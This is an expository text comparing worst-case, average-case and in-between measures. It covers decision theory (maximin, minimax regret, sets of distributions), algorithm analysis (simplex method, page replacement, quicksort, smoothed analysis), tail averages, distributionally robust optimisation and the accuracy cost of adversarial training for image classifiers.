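For the urn, $C$ could contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, the lowest expected values are \$33.33 for bet I, \$0 for II, \$33.33 for III and \$66.67 for IV, which matches the common choices. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains all distributions.

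Gilboa and Schmeidler kept most of the usual axioms for expected utility but weakened the *independence* axiom. Full independence requires that a person who prefers $f$ to $g$ also prefer an even chance of $f$ or $h$ to an even chance of $g$ or $h$, for any third act $h$. The weaker axiom, which Puppe and Schlag call certainty independence, requires this only when $h$ has the same outcome in every state.

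The exception exists because other acts can offset each other's uncertainty. Betting on black and betting on yellow each have a lowest expected value of \$0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so its lowest expected value is \$33.33. An act that pays the same in every state cannot offset another act's uncertainty.

Ellsberg suggested a less cautious rule, which scores an act by a weighted average of its expected value under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected value. If the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour and the weights are equal, the four bets score \$33.33, \$16.67, \$50 and \$66.67. This rule also fits the common choices, so those choices don't show that people consider only the least favourable distribution.

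### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

Critics object that people who use sets of distributions can make plans they will not carry out. Suppose someone prefers bet IV to bet III, but will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between betting on red and betting on black.

If the urn holds $b$ black balls and the ball drawn is not yellow, the probability that it is black is $b/(30+b)$, which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The probability that it is red ranges from 1 down to 1/3. The lowest expected values are now \$33.33 for red and 0 for black, so the person bets on red. Before learning that the ball was not yellow, however, the person's best plan was to bet on black in that case, because that plan amounts to bet IV.

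The same person might pay as much as \$33.33 to avoid free information. Choosing IV immediately guarantees an expected \$66.67, but learning about yellow first leads to a bet on red, which amounts to bet III and guarantees only \$33.33. Someone who maximises expected utility under one distribution never pays to avoid information that affects nothing else, because they can always ignore it and do as well as before.

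Defenders have three main replies, and each has a drawback. One is that people should carry out their original plan and bet on black. But they would then have to choose the bet they now rank lower because of what would have happened if the ball had been yellow, which they now know it is not.

Another reply is that people should predict their later choices and plan around them. They then never abandon a plan, but they still refuse the information. Defenders compare them to a smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house. Critics answer that these people are guarding against the rule that is supposed to make them rational, rather than against a weakness like the smoker's.

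The third reply, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed in 2003, is to allow only sets of distributions that prevent such reversals. The set must then pair every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of red among the other balls. One such pair gives yellow a probability of 2/3 and red a third of the remaining 1/3, or 1/9 overall, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. With this larger set, the lowest expected value of IV falls to 0 while that of III stays at \$33.33. The person now prefers III from the start, so the plan is consistent, but the rule no longer explains the choices that motivated it.

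### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's work on the minimax rule. If $u(a,s)$ is the payoff of act $a$ in state $s$, the rule is

$$\min_a\ \max_s\ \Big[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)\Big]$$

Savage disliked the word "regret" because it suggests an emotion and a person who later learns what they missed. The term refers only to how far an act falls short of the best one available.

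Minimax regret agrees with maximin when the best available payoff is the same in every state, since regret is then a constant minus the payoff. Otherwise the two can differ, as in the earlier example, where system A lost 0 on input $x$ and 10 on input $y$, while system B lost 6 and 4. The minimax rule gave A probability 1/6. A's regret on $y$ is 10 − 4 = 6, because B loses 4 there, and B's regret on $x$ is also 6. Minimax regret therefore gives each system probability 1/2.

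Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence useless. A person about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit in either case. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A person following maximin would buy a new ladder, for a sure payoff of −1.

Now suppose a free test gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test has an expected payoff of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly worse than the −1 from buying a new ladder, so maximin still requires throwing the old one away, whatever the test shows. Minimax regret instead favours following the test, because its largest expected regret is 0.09, while always buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound.

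The economist Charles Manski found the same problem in medicine. Suppose a standard treatment has a known success rate of 50%, a new one has an unknown rate, and doctors have results from a trial of the new one. If the new treatment is worse, any policy that sometimes adopts it has a success rate below 50%. Doctors who follow maximin therefore keep the standard treatment, even if the new one cured 95 of 100 patients in the trial.

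Minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better record. Even a trial with one patient can lower the largest expected regret. If the old treatment has a success rate of 0.5 and the new one has a true success rate of $\beta$, never adopting the new treatment has a largest regret of 1/2. If doctors instead adopt it only when the trial patient recovers, they choose it with probability $\beta$. Their expected regret when $\beta$ is below 0.5 is then $(0.5-\beta)\beta$, which is at most 1/16. The same limit applies when $\beta$ is above 0.5.

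Minimax regret can still ignore what a person believes. In 1954, Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and declining the bet each have a largest possible regret equal to the stake, so the rule recommends tossing a coin. Savage expected his readers to think a bet against obsolescence was a very good investment.

Savage thought the rule most acceptable when its largest regret is small, which easily obtained evidence can often ensure. For example, two people who must place a joint bet on an election might disagree, one certain that 55% of voters support a proposal and the other that 45% do. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks the probability of losing the bet is only about 0.0008. By 1971, however, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

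Herman Chernoff made a different objection in 1954, that the rule violates row adjunction. Savage illustrated the violation with a customer who chooses a duck instead of a chicken because the butcher also has geese. He agreed that a rule with this property can't be identifying the best act, but he regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say which act is best. He added that such behaviour may not be strange for a group, since a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck when it learns that goose is available.

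The property can also invite manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) considers planners who choose among projects proposed by competing firms. In Milnor's table, a firm that wanted act 1 to win could submit the act with payoffs (4, 0, 0, 0), which has no chance of being chosen but raises the regret of act 4. The paper suggests measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which may make such manipulation harder. It also proves that, when the options form a continuous range, rules based on regret avoid the problem only if they take an expected value over the states. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected payoff, because the best payoff in each state doesn't depend on the act chosen.

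Manski defends minimax regret in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). Following the economist Amartya Sen, he argues that violating an axiom such as row adjunction is not in itself a reason to reject a rule. One of Sen's examples is a guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but would leave the last one. The guest has a good reason to let the choice depend on the other options. Manski judges a rule by how well its decisions turn out, and if a choice's largest regret is small, it does nearly as well as the best possible choice in every state.

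This defence works better for a doctor choosing treatments than for a planner facing firms that can add options strategically. Minimax regret also doesn't always make good use of evidence. Manski cites a result by Jörg Stoye about patients who differ in a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure. If doctors assume no connection between the responses of patients with different measurements, the minimax-regret rule makes no use of the trial data, because no earlier patient exactly matches the next one.

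Jeff Dominitz and Manski have proposed using the same approach to evaluate predictive algorithms. Machine-learning researchers usually train an algorithm on part of a data set and test it on the rest, which shows how well it predicts for one population after learning from one sample. Dominitz and Manski would instead consider all the samples the algorithm might have learned from and all the populations it might have to predict for, including future populations that differ from the one in the data. For each population, they would compute the expected loss over samples and compare it with the lowest loss achievable for that population.

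Suppose the lowest achievable error is 5 in one population and 20 in another. Algorithm P has errors of 12 and 21, and Q has errors of 6 and 22. P has the lower worst-case error, but only because the second population is hard for any algorithm. P's largest regret is 7, compared with 2 for Q. The result depends on which populations the evaluators consider possible. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the calculations are often demanding.

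## What the analysis of algorithms shows about each measure

Computer scientists can prove how long a program takes in the worst case or on average, and they can also time it on real problems. Comparing the proven times with the observed ones is an unusually direct way to check the two measures. A measure is a useful guide if it predicts the observed times and ranks the faster program first. Both measures have failed this check on well-known algorithms.

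### The simplex method

A *linear program* is the problem of maximising a linear function, such as a factory's profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. With $d$ variables, the permitted solutions form a flat-sided region of $d$-dimensional space, called a polyhedron, and it is usually enough to search its corners for a best solution. George Dantzig's *simplex method*, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a *pivot rule* determines which one the method follows.

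The simplex method works very well in practice. Roughgarden notes in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2018) that it routinely solves problems with millions of variables and constraints. According to Bach and Huiberts in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions.

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs that force the method to take exponentially many steps. Their region is a slightly squashed cube. The task is to maximise $x_d$ subject to

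$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \quad (j = 2, \dots, d)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1/2. At every corner, each variable is at its lower or upper limit. Suppose $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, and the pivot rule switches the lowest-numbered variable whose switch raises $x_3$. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the values of $x_3$ are 0, 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.75, 0.8125, 0.9375 and 1. The method visits all eight corners, although a single edge joins the first to the last.

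In $d$ dimensions, the same walk takes $2^d - 1$ steps. For $d = 50$, that is about $10^{15}$ steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second. Researchers have since found examples that take exponentially many steps for almost every major pivot rule.

The worst case was also a poor basis for ranking the available methods. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that the *ellipsoid method* solves every linear program in polynomial time. Its worst case is far better than the simplex method's, but in practice it is too slow to compete. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, perform well both in the worst case and in practice.

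### Page replacement

A computer's cache holds up to $k$ blocks of data, called pages. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache (a fault), the computer must fetch it from slower memory and evict another page to make room. The *least recently used* (LRU) policy evicts the page that has gone longest without a request. *First in, first out* (FIFO) evicts the page that has been in the cache longest. LRU usually causes fewer faults than FIFO because programs tend to request the same pages again soon, a pattern called locality of reference.

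For example, suppose a cache holds two pages and a program requests A, B, A, C, A, D, A, B and so on, with A every other time. LRU always keeps A, so it faults on half the requests. FIFO keeps evicting A because A has been in the cache longest, and once the pattern settles it faults on three requests out of four.

The worst case doesn't reflect this difference. An opponent with $k+1$ pages can always request the one that is missing, so every deterministic policy has a worst-case fault rate of 100%. *Competitive analysis*, which Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan applied to this problem in 1985, is meant to be fairer because it compares a policy with the best one that knows all future requests. That ideal policy faults at most about once every $k$ requests on the opponent's sequence. LRU and FIFO can therefore both fault $k$ times as often as the ideal policy. Neither does worse, apart from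 a fixed number of faults at the start, so they also get the same score under competitive analysis.

Susanne Albers, Lene Favrholdt and Oliver Giel separated LRU from FIFO in 2005 by considering only request sequences in which any $w$ consecutive requests involve at most $f(w)$ different pages. For each suitable $f$ and each cache size $k$, they found a fault rate that no deterministic policy can beat in the worst case and that LRU never exceeds. FIFO exceeds it for some choices of $f$ and $k$. If $f(w)$ is $\sqrt{w}$, rounded up, the rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and Roughgarden gives a limit of 1% for a cache of 10,000 pages. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but only for inputs that resemble real ones.

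### Roughgarden's diagnosis

In his introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, Roughgarden separates three goals of analysing an algorithm: predicting its speed, ranking it against other algorithms, and giving researchers a target that helps them invent better ones. He considers the worst case very successful as a target, since it has led to thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful, but its record on ranking is mixed.

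The worst case predicts an algorithm's running time accurately only when the algorithm takes about the same time on all inputs of a given size. Merge sort, for example, takes time proportional to $n\log n$ to sort $n$ items, whether or not they are already in order, so its worst case describes every run fairly well. The simplex method's running time varies enormously between inputs of the same size, so its worst case is a poor guide to its other runs.

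Roughgarden traces the failures to the lack of any model of the data. He writes that if the worst case has an implicit model, it is "Murphy's Law", in which whatever can go wrong for this particular algorithm does. He calls this paranoid and incoherent outside security applications, because the assumed inputs change with the algorithm. LRU is better than FIFO because of a property of real requests, and a measure that treats all request sequences alike cannot account for that property.

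The lack of a data model is also a strength because, as Henzinger noted, someone who writes a programming language's standard sorting routine can't know what lists people will sort.

### Quicksort, hash tables and hidden cliques

Average-case analysis relies on a model of the data, and its conclusions can be wrong when the model is wrong. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, the *pivot*, comparing every other item with it, and then sorting the smaller and larger items separately in the same way. The simplest version always uses the first item as the pivot.

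If all orderings of the list are equally likely, the expected number of comparisons is easy to calculate. Number the items from smallest to largest. Quicksort compares items $i$ and $j$ only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item between them does, because a pivot between them sends them to different sides. That has probability $2/(j-i+1)$, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{2}{j-i+1} = 2(n+1)H_n - 4n, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

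For 1,000 items, the average is about 11,000 comparisons. But if the list is already sorted, the first item is always the smallest, so each round removes only the pivot. The total is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, which is the most possible and about 45 times the average.

Fewer than one ordering in $10^{2{,}266}$ is this slow, so these orderings barely affect the average under the uniform distribution. But sorted lists are common in practice, since people often sort a file again after adding a few records or none. Always using the middle item as the pivot makes sorting these lists fast, but sorting is then slow for other orderings.

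Hash tables have a similar weakness. A hash table stores each item in one of several buckets, and a formula called the hash function computes the bucket from the item's key, such as a name. Suppose a program inserts 1,000 keys into 1,000 buckets and compares each new key with those already in its bucket. There are 499,500 pairs of keys, and if the buckets are effectively random, each pair shares a bucket with probability 1/1,000, so the program makes about 500 comparisons on average. If all the keys land in one bucket, it makes 499,500. People who knew the hash function of a widely used program have deliberately chosen such keys and kept a server busy for a long time with a small amount of data.

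An average can also favour a method that exploits a peculiarity of the distribution. Roughgarden's example is the search for a hidden *clique*, a group of people in a network who all know one another. Suppose each pair of people in a network of 10,000 is friends with probability one half, and someone then makes 1,000 of them all friends with each other. People outside the clique have about 5,000 friends, with a standard deviation of 50, while clique members have about 5,500. An algorithm that returns the 1,000 people with the most friends almost always finds the clique.

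If an opponent ends about 1,000 of each clique member's friendships with outsiders, the algorithm returns the wrong people, because clique members now have about 4,500 friends each, compared with about 4,890 for outsiders. The clique is still intact and, if anything, stands out more, because its members have fewer ties to anyone else. Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer designed a more elaborate algorithm that still finds the clique after such deletions.

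### Making the average hold for every input

A programmer can remove quicksort's dependence on the input distribution by shuffling the list before sorting it or, equivalently, by choosing each pivot at random. Shuffling makes every ordering equally likely, as the average-case analysis assumes, whatever the original order was. Quicksort therefore makes an expected 11,000 comparisons on any list of 1,000 different items, including a sorted one.

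The same idea works for hash tables. The program picks its hash function at random from a family in which any two different keys share a bucket with probability at most $1/m$. For any 1,000 keys fixed beforehand, the expected number of comparisons is then at most about 500.

An unlucky series of random pivots can still lead to 499,500 comparisons, but the probability of this now depends on the program's own random numbers, so a list that was slow to sort once need not be slow the next time. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the guarantee fails if the input is chosen with knowledge of those numbers. For example, an attacker who works out the hash function, perhaps by timing the server's replies, can again choose keys that share a bucket.

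Shuffling works because a list has the same sorted order whatever order it starts in. A linear program can't be randomized this way, because replacing its constraints with random ones would change the answer. Random pivot rules help the simplex method, but the best bound proved for them so far grows faster than any polynomial.

### Smoothed analysis

Average-case analysis predicted that the simplex method is fast. In the 1970s and 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that versions of it take polynomial time on average for several kinds of random linear program. Few people found this a full explanation, because real linear programs have a structure that random ones lack. Manthey and Röglin's survey, *Smoothed Analysis*, adds that the distribution of real inputs is usually unknown and differs between applications, and that even a known distribution would probably be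 too complicated to use in a proof.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two measures. An opponent picks any input $x$, and nature then adds a small amount of random noise. The smoothed cost is the highest expected cost that the opponent can cause:

$$C_{\text{smooth}}(n, \sigma) = \max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[C(x + \sigma g)\big]$$

Here $x$ ranges over inputs of size $n$, $g$ is random noise, usually from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise relative to the magnitude of the input. When $\sigma$ is zero, this is the worst-case cost. When $\sigma$ is so large that $x$ is negligible compared with the noise, it is an average-case cost.

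In between, the formula depends on how the slow inputs are arranged. Suppose two algorithms each take a number from 0 to 1,000 as input, and each runs for 1 step on 99% of inputs and 1,000 steps on the rest. The first algorithm's slow inputs form one block, from 495 to 505. The second algorithm's slow inputs form 10,000 intervals, each 0.001 wide and spaced evenly across the range. The noise in this table is uniform to keep the arithmetic simple.

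| Noise | Smoothed cost, one block | Smoothed cost, slivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Up to ±0.001 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Up to ±0.01 | 1,000 | 50.95 |
| Up to ±1 | 1,000 | 10.99 |
| Up to ±50 | 100.9 | 10.99 |
| Up to ±500 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The two algorithms have the same worst case and the same average. When noise of up to ±1 is added to the input, an opponent can still choose inputs that make the first algorithm slow every time, but the second is slow only 1% of the time. A low smoothed running time means that slow inputs are rare in every neighbourhood, which a low ordinary average doesn't guarantee.

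Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. They added independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the constraints, and showed that the expected number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of variables $d$, the number of constraints $n$ and $1/\sigma$. This version uses the *shadow vertex* pivot rule, which projects the polyhedron onto a plane and follows the boundary of its shadow.

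Their first bound was enormous. It grew like $n^{86}d^{55}\sigma^{-30}$, so even with ten constraints the first factor is $10^{86}$. After several rounds of improvements by other researchers, Bach and Huiberts brought it down to

$$O\big(\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}\big)$$

Halving the noise now raises the bound by about 41%, whereas it raised the original bound about a billionfold. Their version of the method first solves the problem for a randomly chosen objective and then moves towards the real one, so part of the randomness comes from the algorithm itself. They also proved that on some inputs with a very large number of constraints, every simplex method needs a number of steps that grows like $\sigma^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound's dependence on noise is close to the best possible. The bound still grows faster with $d$ than the roughly linear growth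 that people observe.

Smoothed analysis has also helped to explain other algorithms, such as the *k-means* method, which sorts data points into clusters by alternately assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the middle of its points. The method can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case but is fast in practice, and its smoothed running time is polynomial. But that bound includes a factor of $n^{34}$ for $n$ data points, and Manthey and Röglin describe many such results as more qualitative than quantitative.

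### Does the noise resemble real problems?

A smoothed bound explains an algorithm's speed only if real inputs resemble the noisy ones. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, argue that real linear programs do not. In most practical problems, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the table of constraints are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Normally distributed noise makes every entry non-zero, so these problems have a probability of zero under the model.

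Spielman and Teng saw this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. The explanation still fails for at least one pivot rule. Under the rule that picks the lowest-numbered variable, the Klee-Minty example remains exponentially slow as long as every occurrence of $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1/2, even if the occurrences differ. If they all start at 1/4, a small amount of noise leaves the long walk unchanged.

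Another objection concerns what the noise represents. If it represents rounding or measurement error, the theory seems to imply that less precise data should make solvers faster. Manuals for commercial solvers instead recommend precise data, because imprecise data can cause numerical trouble. Entries in real data may also depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. In the standard test problem PILOT4, changing each untidy-looking number in one constraint by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

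Bach and colleagues propose modelling the software as well as its inputs. They read the code of two open-source solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and interviewed developers. Solvers typically accept a solution that breaks a constraint by up to about one part in a million. To run faster, many also make random changes of about that size to the limits or the objective before they start, but they leave the constraint table as the user wrote it.

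Bach and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about how users scale their problems, a simplex method with such random changes takes a polynomial number of steps in expectation. Making these changes is closer to shuffling a list than to smoothed analysis, since the algorithm supplies the noise. Unlike shuffling, it changes the problem slightly, which is acceptable because the user has already agreed to a small error. The proof still relies on exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, so it too applies to a simplified solver.

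### Linear programming in late 2026

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes AI-written papers, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that settled two of the main open questions about the worst case. One question is how many edges the shortest route between two corners of a polyhedron can need, given its number of facets $n$ and its dimension $d$. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that $n-d$ edges are always enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its shortest route was only about 5% longer than Hirsch's limit, and many researchers still hoped for a polynomial limit. The new paper proves that no polynomial limit exists.

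This is a stronger negative result than the Klee-Minty example, in which a route of one edge existed but the pivot rule did not take it. On the new polyhedra, every route between some pairs of corners is too long, so no pivot rule could make a simplex method that visits only exact corners run in polynomial time on all inputs.

The practical effect is slight. Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest of these polyhedra has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and that real solvers don't restrict themselves to exact corners. Together, the disproof and the earlier result on random changes to the limits prove that such changes can make the simplex method faster.

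The other paper gives a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, whereas the ellipsoid method needs more operations when the input numbers have more digits. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still called the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm an outstanding open question. The question was also ninth on Smale's list of major problems for mathematics (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

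Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in which both players see every move. Mean-payoff games reduce to these games, so they now have a polynomial-time algorithm too, which improves on the quasipolynomial ones from October.

The new linear programming algorithm has a better worst case than every simplex method that keeps to exact corners. The ellipsoid method had a similar advantage in 1979, when examples that take the simplex method exponential time were already known. People kept using the simplex method because it was faster on the problems they had.

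## Quantiles, tail averages and sets of distributions

Smoothed analysis combines the worst case with the average by adding noise to the input. Other measures between the two can be calculated from just the loss on each run and its probability. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely runs, of which 95 have a loss of 1, four have a loss of 10 and one has a loss of 100. The mean loss is 2.35 and the maximum is 100.

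The 95% *quantile* is the lowest number that at least 95% of runs do not exceed, which is 1 here. The *tail average* over the worst 5% is the mean of the five highest results, (4 × 10 + 100)/5 = 28. The quantile would stay at 1 if any of those five results were higher, and the tail average would stay at 28 if any of the other 95 were lower.

| Costs | Mean | 95% quantile | Average of worst five | Maximum |
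|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.35 | 1 | 28 | 100 |
| The worst run costs 10,000 | 101.35 | 1 | 2,008 | 10,000 |
| The four runs at 10 cost 100 | 5.95 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The 95 cheap runs cost 5 | 6.15 | 5 | 28 | 100 |

The quantile does not reflect how bad the worst five runs are, and the maximum does not reflect how many runs are that bad. The tail average leaves out the 95 runs with the lowest costs. The mean depends on the cost of every run, but not on how the total is divided among them. The last two rows therefore have similar means, although the extra cost falls on four runs in one and on 95 in the other.

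Quantiles can also mislead when delays add up. Suppose each of two servers independently delays 4% of requests by 10 seconds and answers the rest at once. Each has a 95% quantile of 0. A request that needs both servers is delayed with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so its 95% quantile is 10 seconds. The tail averages are 8 seconds for each server and 10.32 seconds for the two together. The tail average of a sum never exceeds the sum of the tail averages, so adding upper limits on the parts' tail averages gives an upper limit on the tail average of the whole.

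### Two formulas for the tail average

In finance, the tail average is usually called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. With a tail fraction of $a$, the score is the mean when $a = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $a$ shrinks. When only part of a run falls within the tail, only that part counts. For example, the worst 2.5% of the runs above consist of the run at 100 and one and a half of the runs at 10, so the tail average is (100 + 15)/2.5 = 46.

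Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a formula that finds the tail average without sorting the runs. (They label it by $1-a$, so the average over the worst 5% is their CVaR at 0.95.) If $C$ is the cost of a run under the distribution $\mu$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_a(C) = \min_t\ \Big[\,t + \frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big]\Big]$$

In the example, $t = 0$ gives 20 × 2.35 = 47, $t = 1$ gives 1 + 20 × 1.35 = 28, and $t = 20$ gives 20 + 20 × 0.8 = 36. The minimum is 28, which occurs at any $t$ from 1 to 10. A designer who wants a low tail average can therefore adjust $t$ and the system together with ordinary minimisation methods.

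The tail average is also the highest expected cost that a limited change in the probabilities can cause. Suppose the environment can make each run up to $1/a$ times as likely. With $a = 0.05$, each run's probability can rise from 1% to 20%. To do the most damage, the environment gives 20% to the most expensive run, 20% to the next, and so on. Five runs use up all the probability, and the expected cost is 0.2 × (100 + 4 × 10) = 28. In general,

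$$\text{CVaR}_a(C) = \max_\nu\ \big\{\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[C] \;:\; \nu(r) \le \mu(r)/a \text{ for every run } r\,\big\}$$

To see why no permitted distribution $\nu$ does worse, take any number $t$. A cost $C$ is never more than $t + \max(C-t, 0)$, and $\nu$ is never more than $\mu/a$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[C] \;\le\; t + \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\max(C-t,0)\big] \;\le\; t + \frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max(C-t,0)\big]$$

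By the first formula, the minimum of the right side over $t$ is the tail average. A distribution attains this value by giving the highest-cost runs as much probability as allowed before moving to the next. When costs are never negative, setting $t = 0$ gives the earlier $K$-times bound with $K = 1/a$, which is 47 here. The tail average is the tightest bound of this kind, and it also holds for negative costs.

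### Preparing for a set of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* extends this idea to other sets of distributions. The designer picks a set $\mathcal{P}$ and chooses the system $S$ with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in it:

$$\min_S\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[C_S]$$

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule written for costs, so it again ranges from the average-case value, when the set contains one distribution, to the worst-case value, when it contains all distributions. Enlarging the set never lowers a system's score, so a designer who chooses a larger set is being more cautious.

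Many sets contain every distribution within some distance of a *reference distribution*, which usually comes from data. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes two standard kinds of distance. One is a *φ-divergence*, which depends on how much likelier or less likely each input becomes:

$$D_\phi(Q, P) = \sum_x P(x)\;\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. The tail average corresponds to a $\phi$ that is 0 up to $1/a$ and infinite above it. The set contains every distribution whose divergence from the reference is at most $r$, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the size parameter.

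With the chi-squared divergence and a moderate $r$, the highest expected cost is the mean plus $\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations. The 100 runs have a standard deviation of about 9.97, so the score is 2.35 for $r = 0$, about 3.35 for $r = 0.01$ and about 12.3 for $r = 1$. It reaches the maximum of 100 at $r = 99$, where the set is large enough to include a distribution that makes the worst run certain.

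The other distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the input is the load on a server, a distance of 0.1 allows 1% of the probability to move to loads 10 units heavier. Distributions in the set can therefore give probability to loads that never occurred in the data. Those in a chi-squared or Kullback-Leibler set can't, because an input with zero probability under the reference has zero probability throughout the set.

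A designer can also specify *moments*, such as the mean and variance, and allow every distribution that matches them. In the file-fetching game, the mean fetch time was 3.29 seconds, so by Markov's inequality at most 3.29% of fetches could take 100 seconds or more. Specifying the variance as well, about 1.49, lowers that limit to about one fetch in 6,300. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) uses both distance-based and moment-based sets in engineering design.

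Another approach assumes a limit on how many inputs can go wrong at once. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which normally takes 1 second but can take 3. The worst case is 30 seconds. If at most two steps can be slow, the worst case is 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14 seconds. Setting the limit doesn't require a full probability model, but one can help. If each step is slow with probability 10%, independently of the others, more than two are slow in about 7% of jobs.

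### Sets that are too small or too large

If the set is too small, the true distribution may lie outside it, and the guarantee then fails. The tail average of 28 assumes that the run costing 100 has a probability of at most 20%. If its probability rises to 50%, the expected cost is more than 50.

Small samples make this more likely. If a designer observes 100 independent runs of the system above, there is a 37% chance that none costs 100. In that case, a Kullback-Leibler set around the observations excludes the cost of 100, however large its radius. Increasing $r$ makes the designer more cautious only about the costs that occurred.

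If the set is too large, the designer may choose a system with a higher average cost to guard against changes that never happen. Suppose a second system costs 20 on every run. The first system averages 2.35 under the original distribution, but a designer who allows runs to become more than about 14 times as likely would prefer the second, and would incur 20 per run instead of 2.35 if the probabilities didn't change.

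More data can justify a smaller set of distributions if the main worry is sampling error. But past data can't show how far the inputs will change, so the size of the set remains partly a judgement.

### What worst-case training costs image classifiers

Machine learning offers a large body of evidence on the price of caution. An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can often be made to fail by changes to the pixels that people don't notice. *Adversarial training* tries to prevent this. If $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

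$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

This "average of worst" measure takes the worst change to each image and then averages over the images. In practice, an attack program searches for a damaging change, and the classifier then trains on the altered image.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for each test. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

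| Test and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

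About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. Among exact matches, the average losses ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Two of the robust classifiers were slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

The comparison includes classifiers from as late as 2024, and the newer ones were generally more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that it is, and work that reconciles the two goals by defining robustness differently. A survey of existing classifiers can show how large the loss has been, but not whether a better method could remove it.

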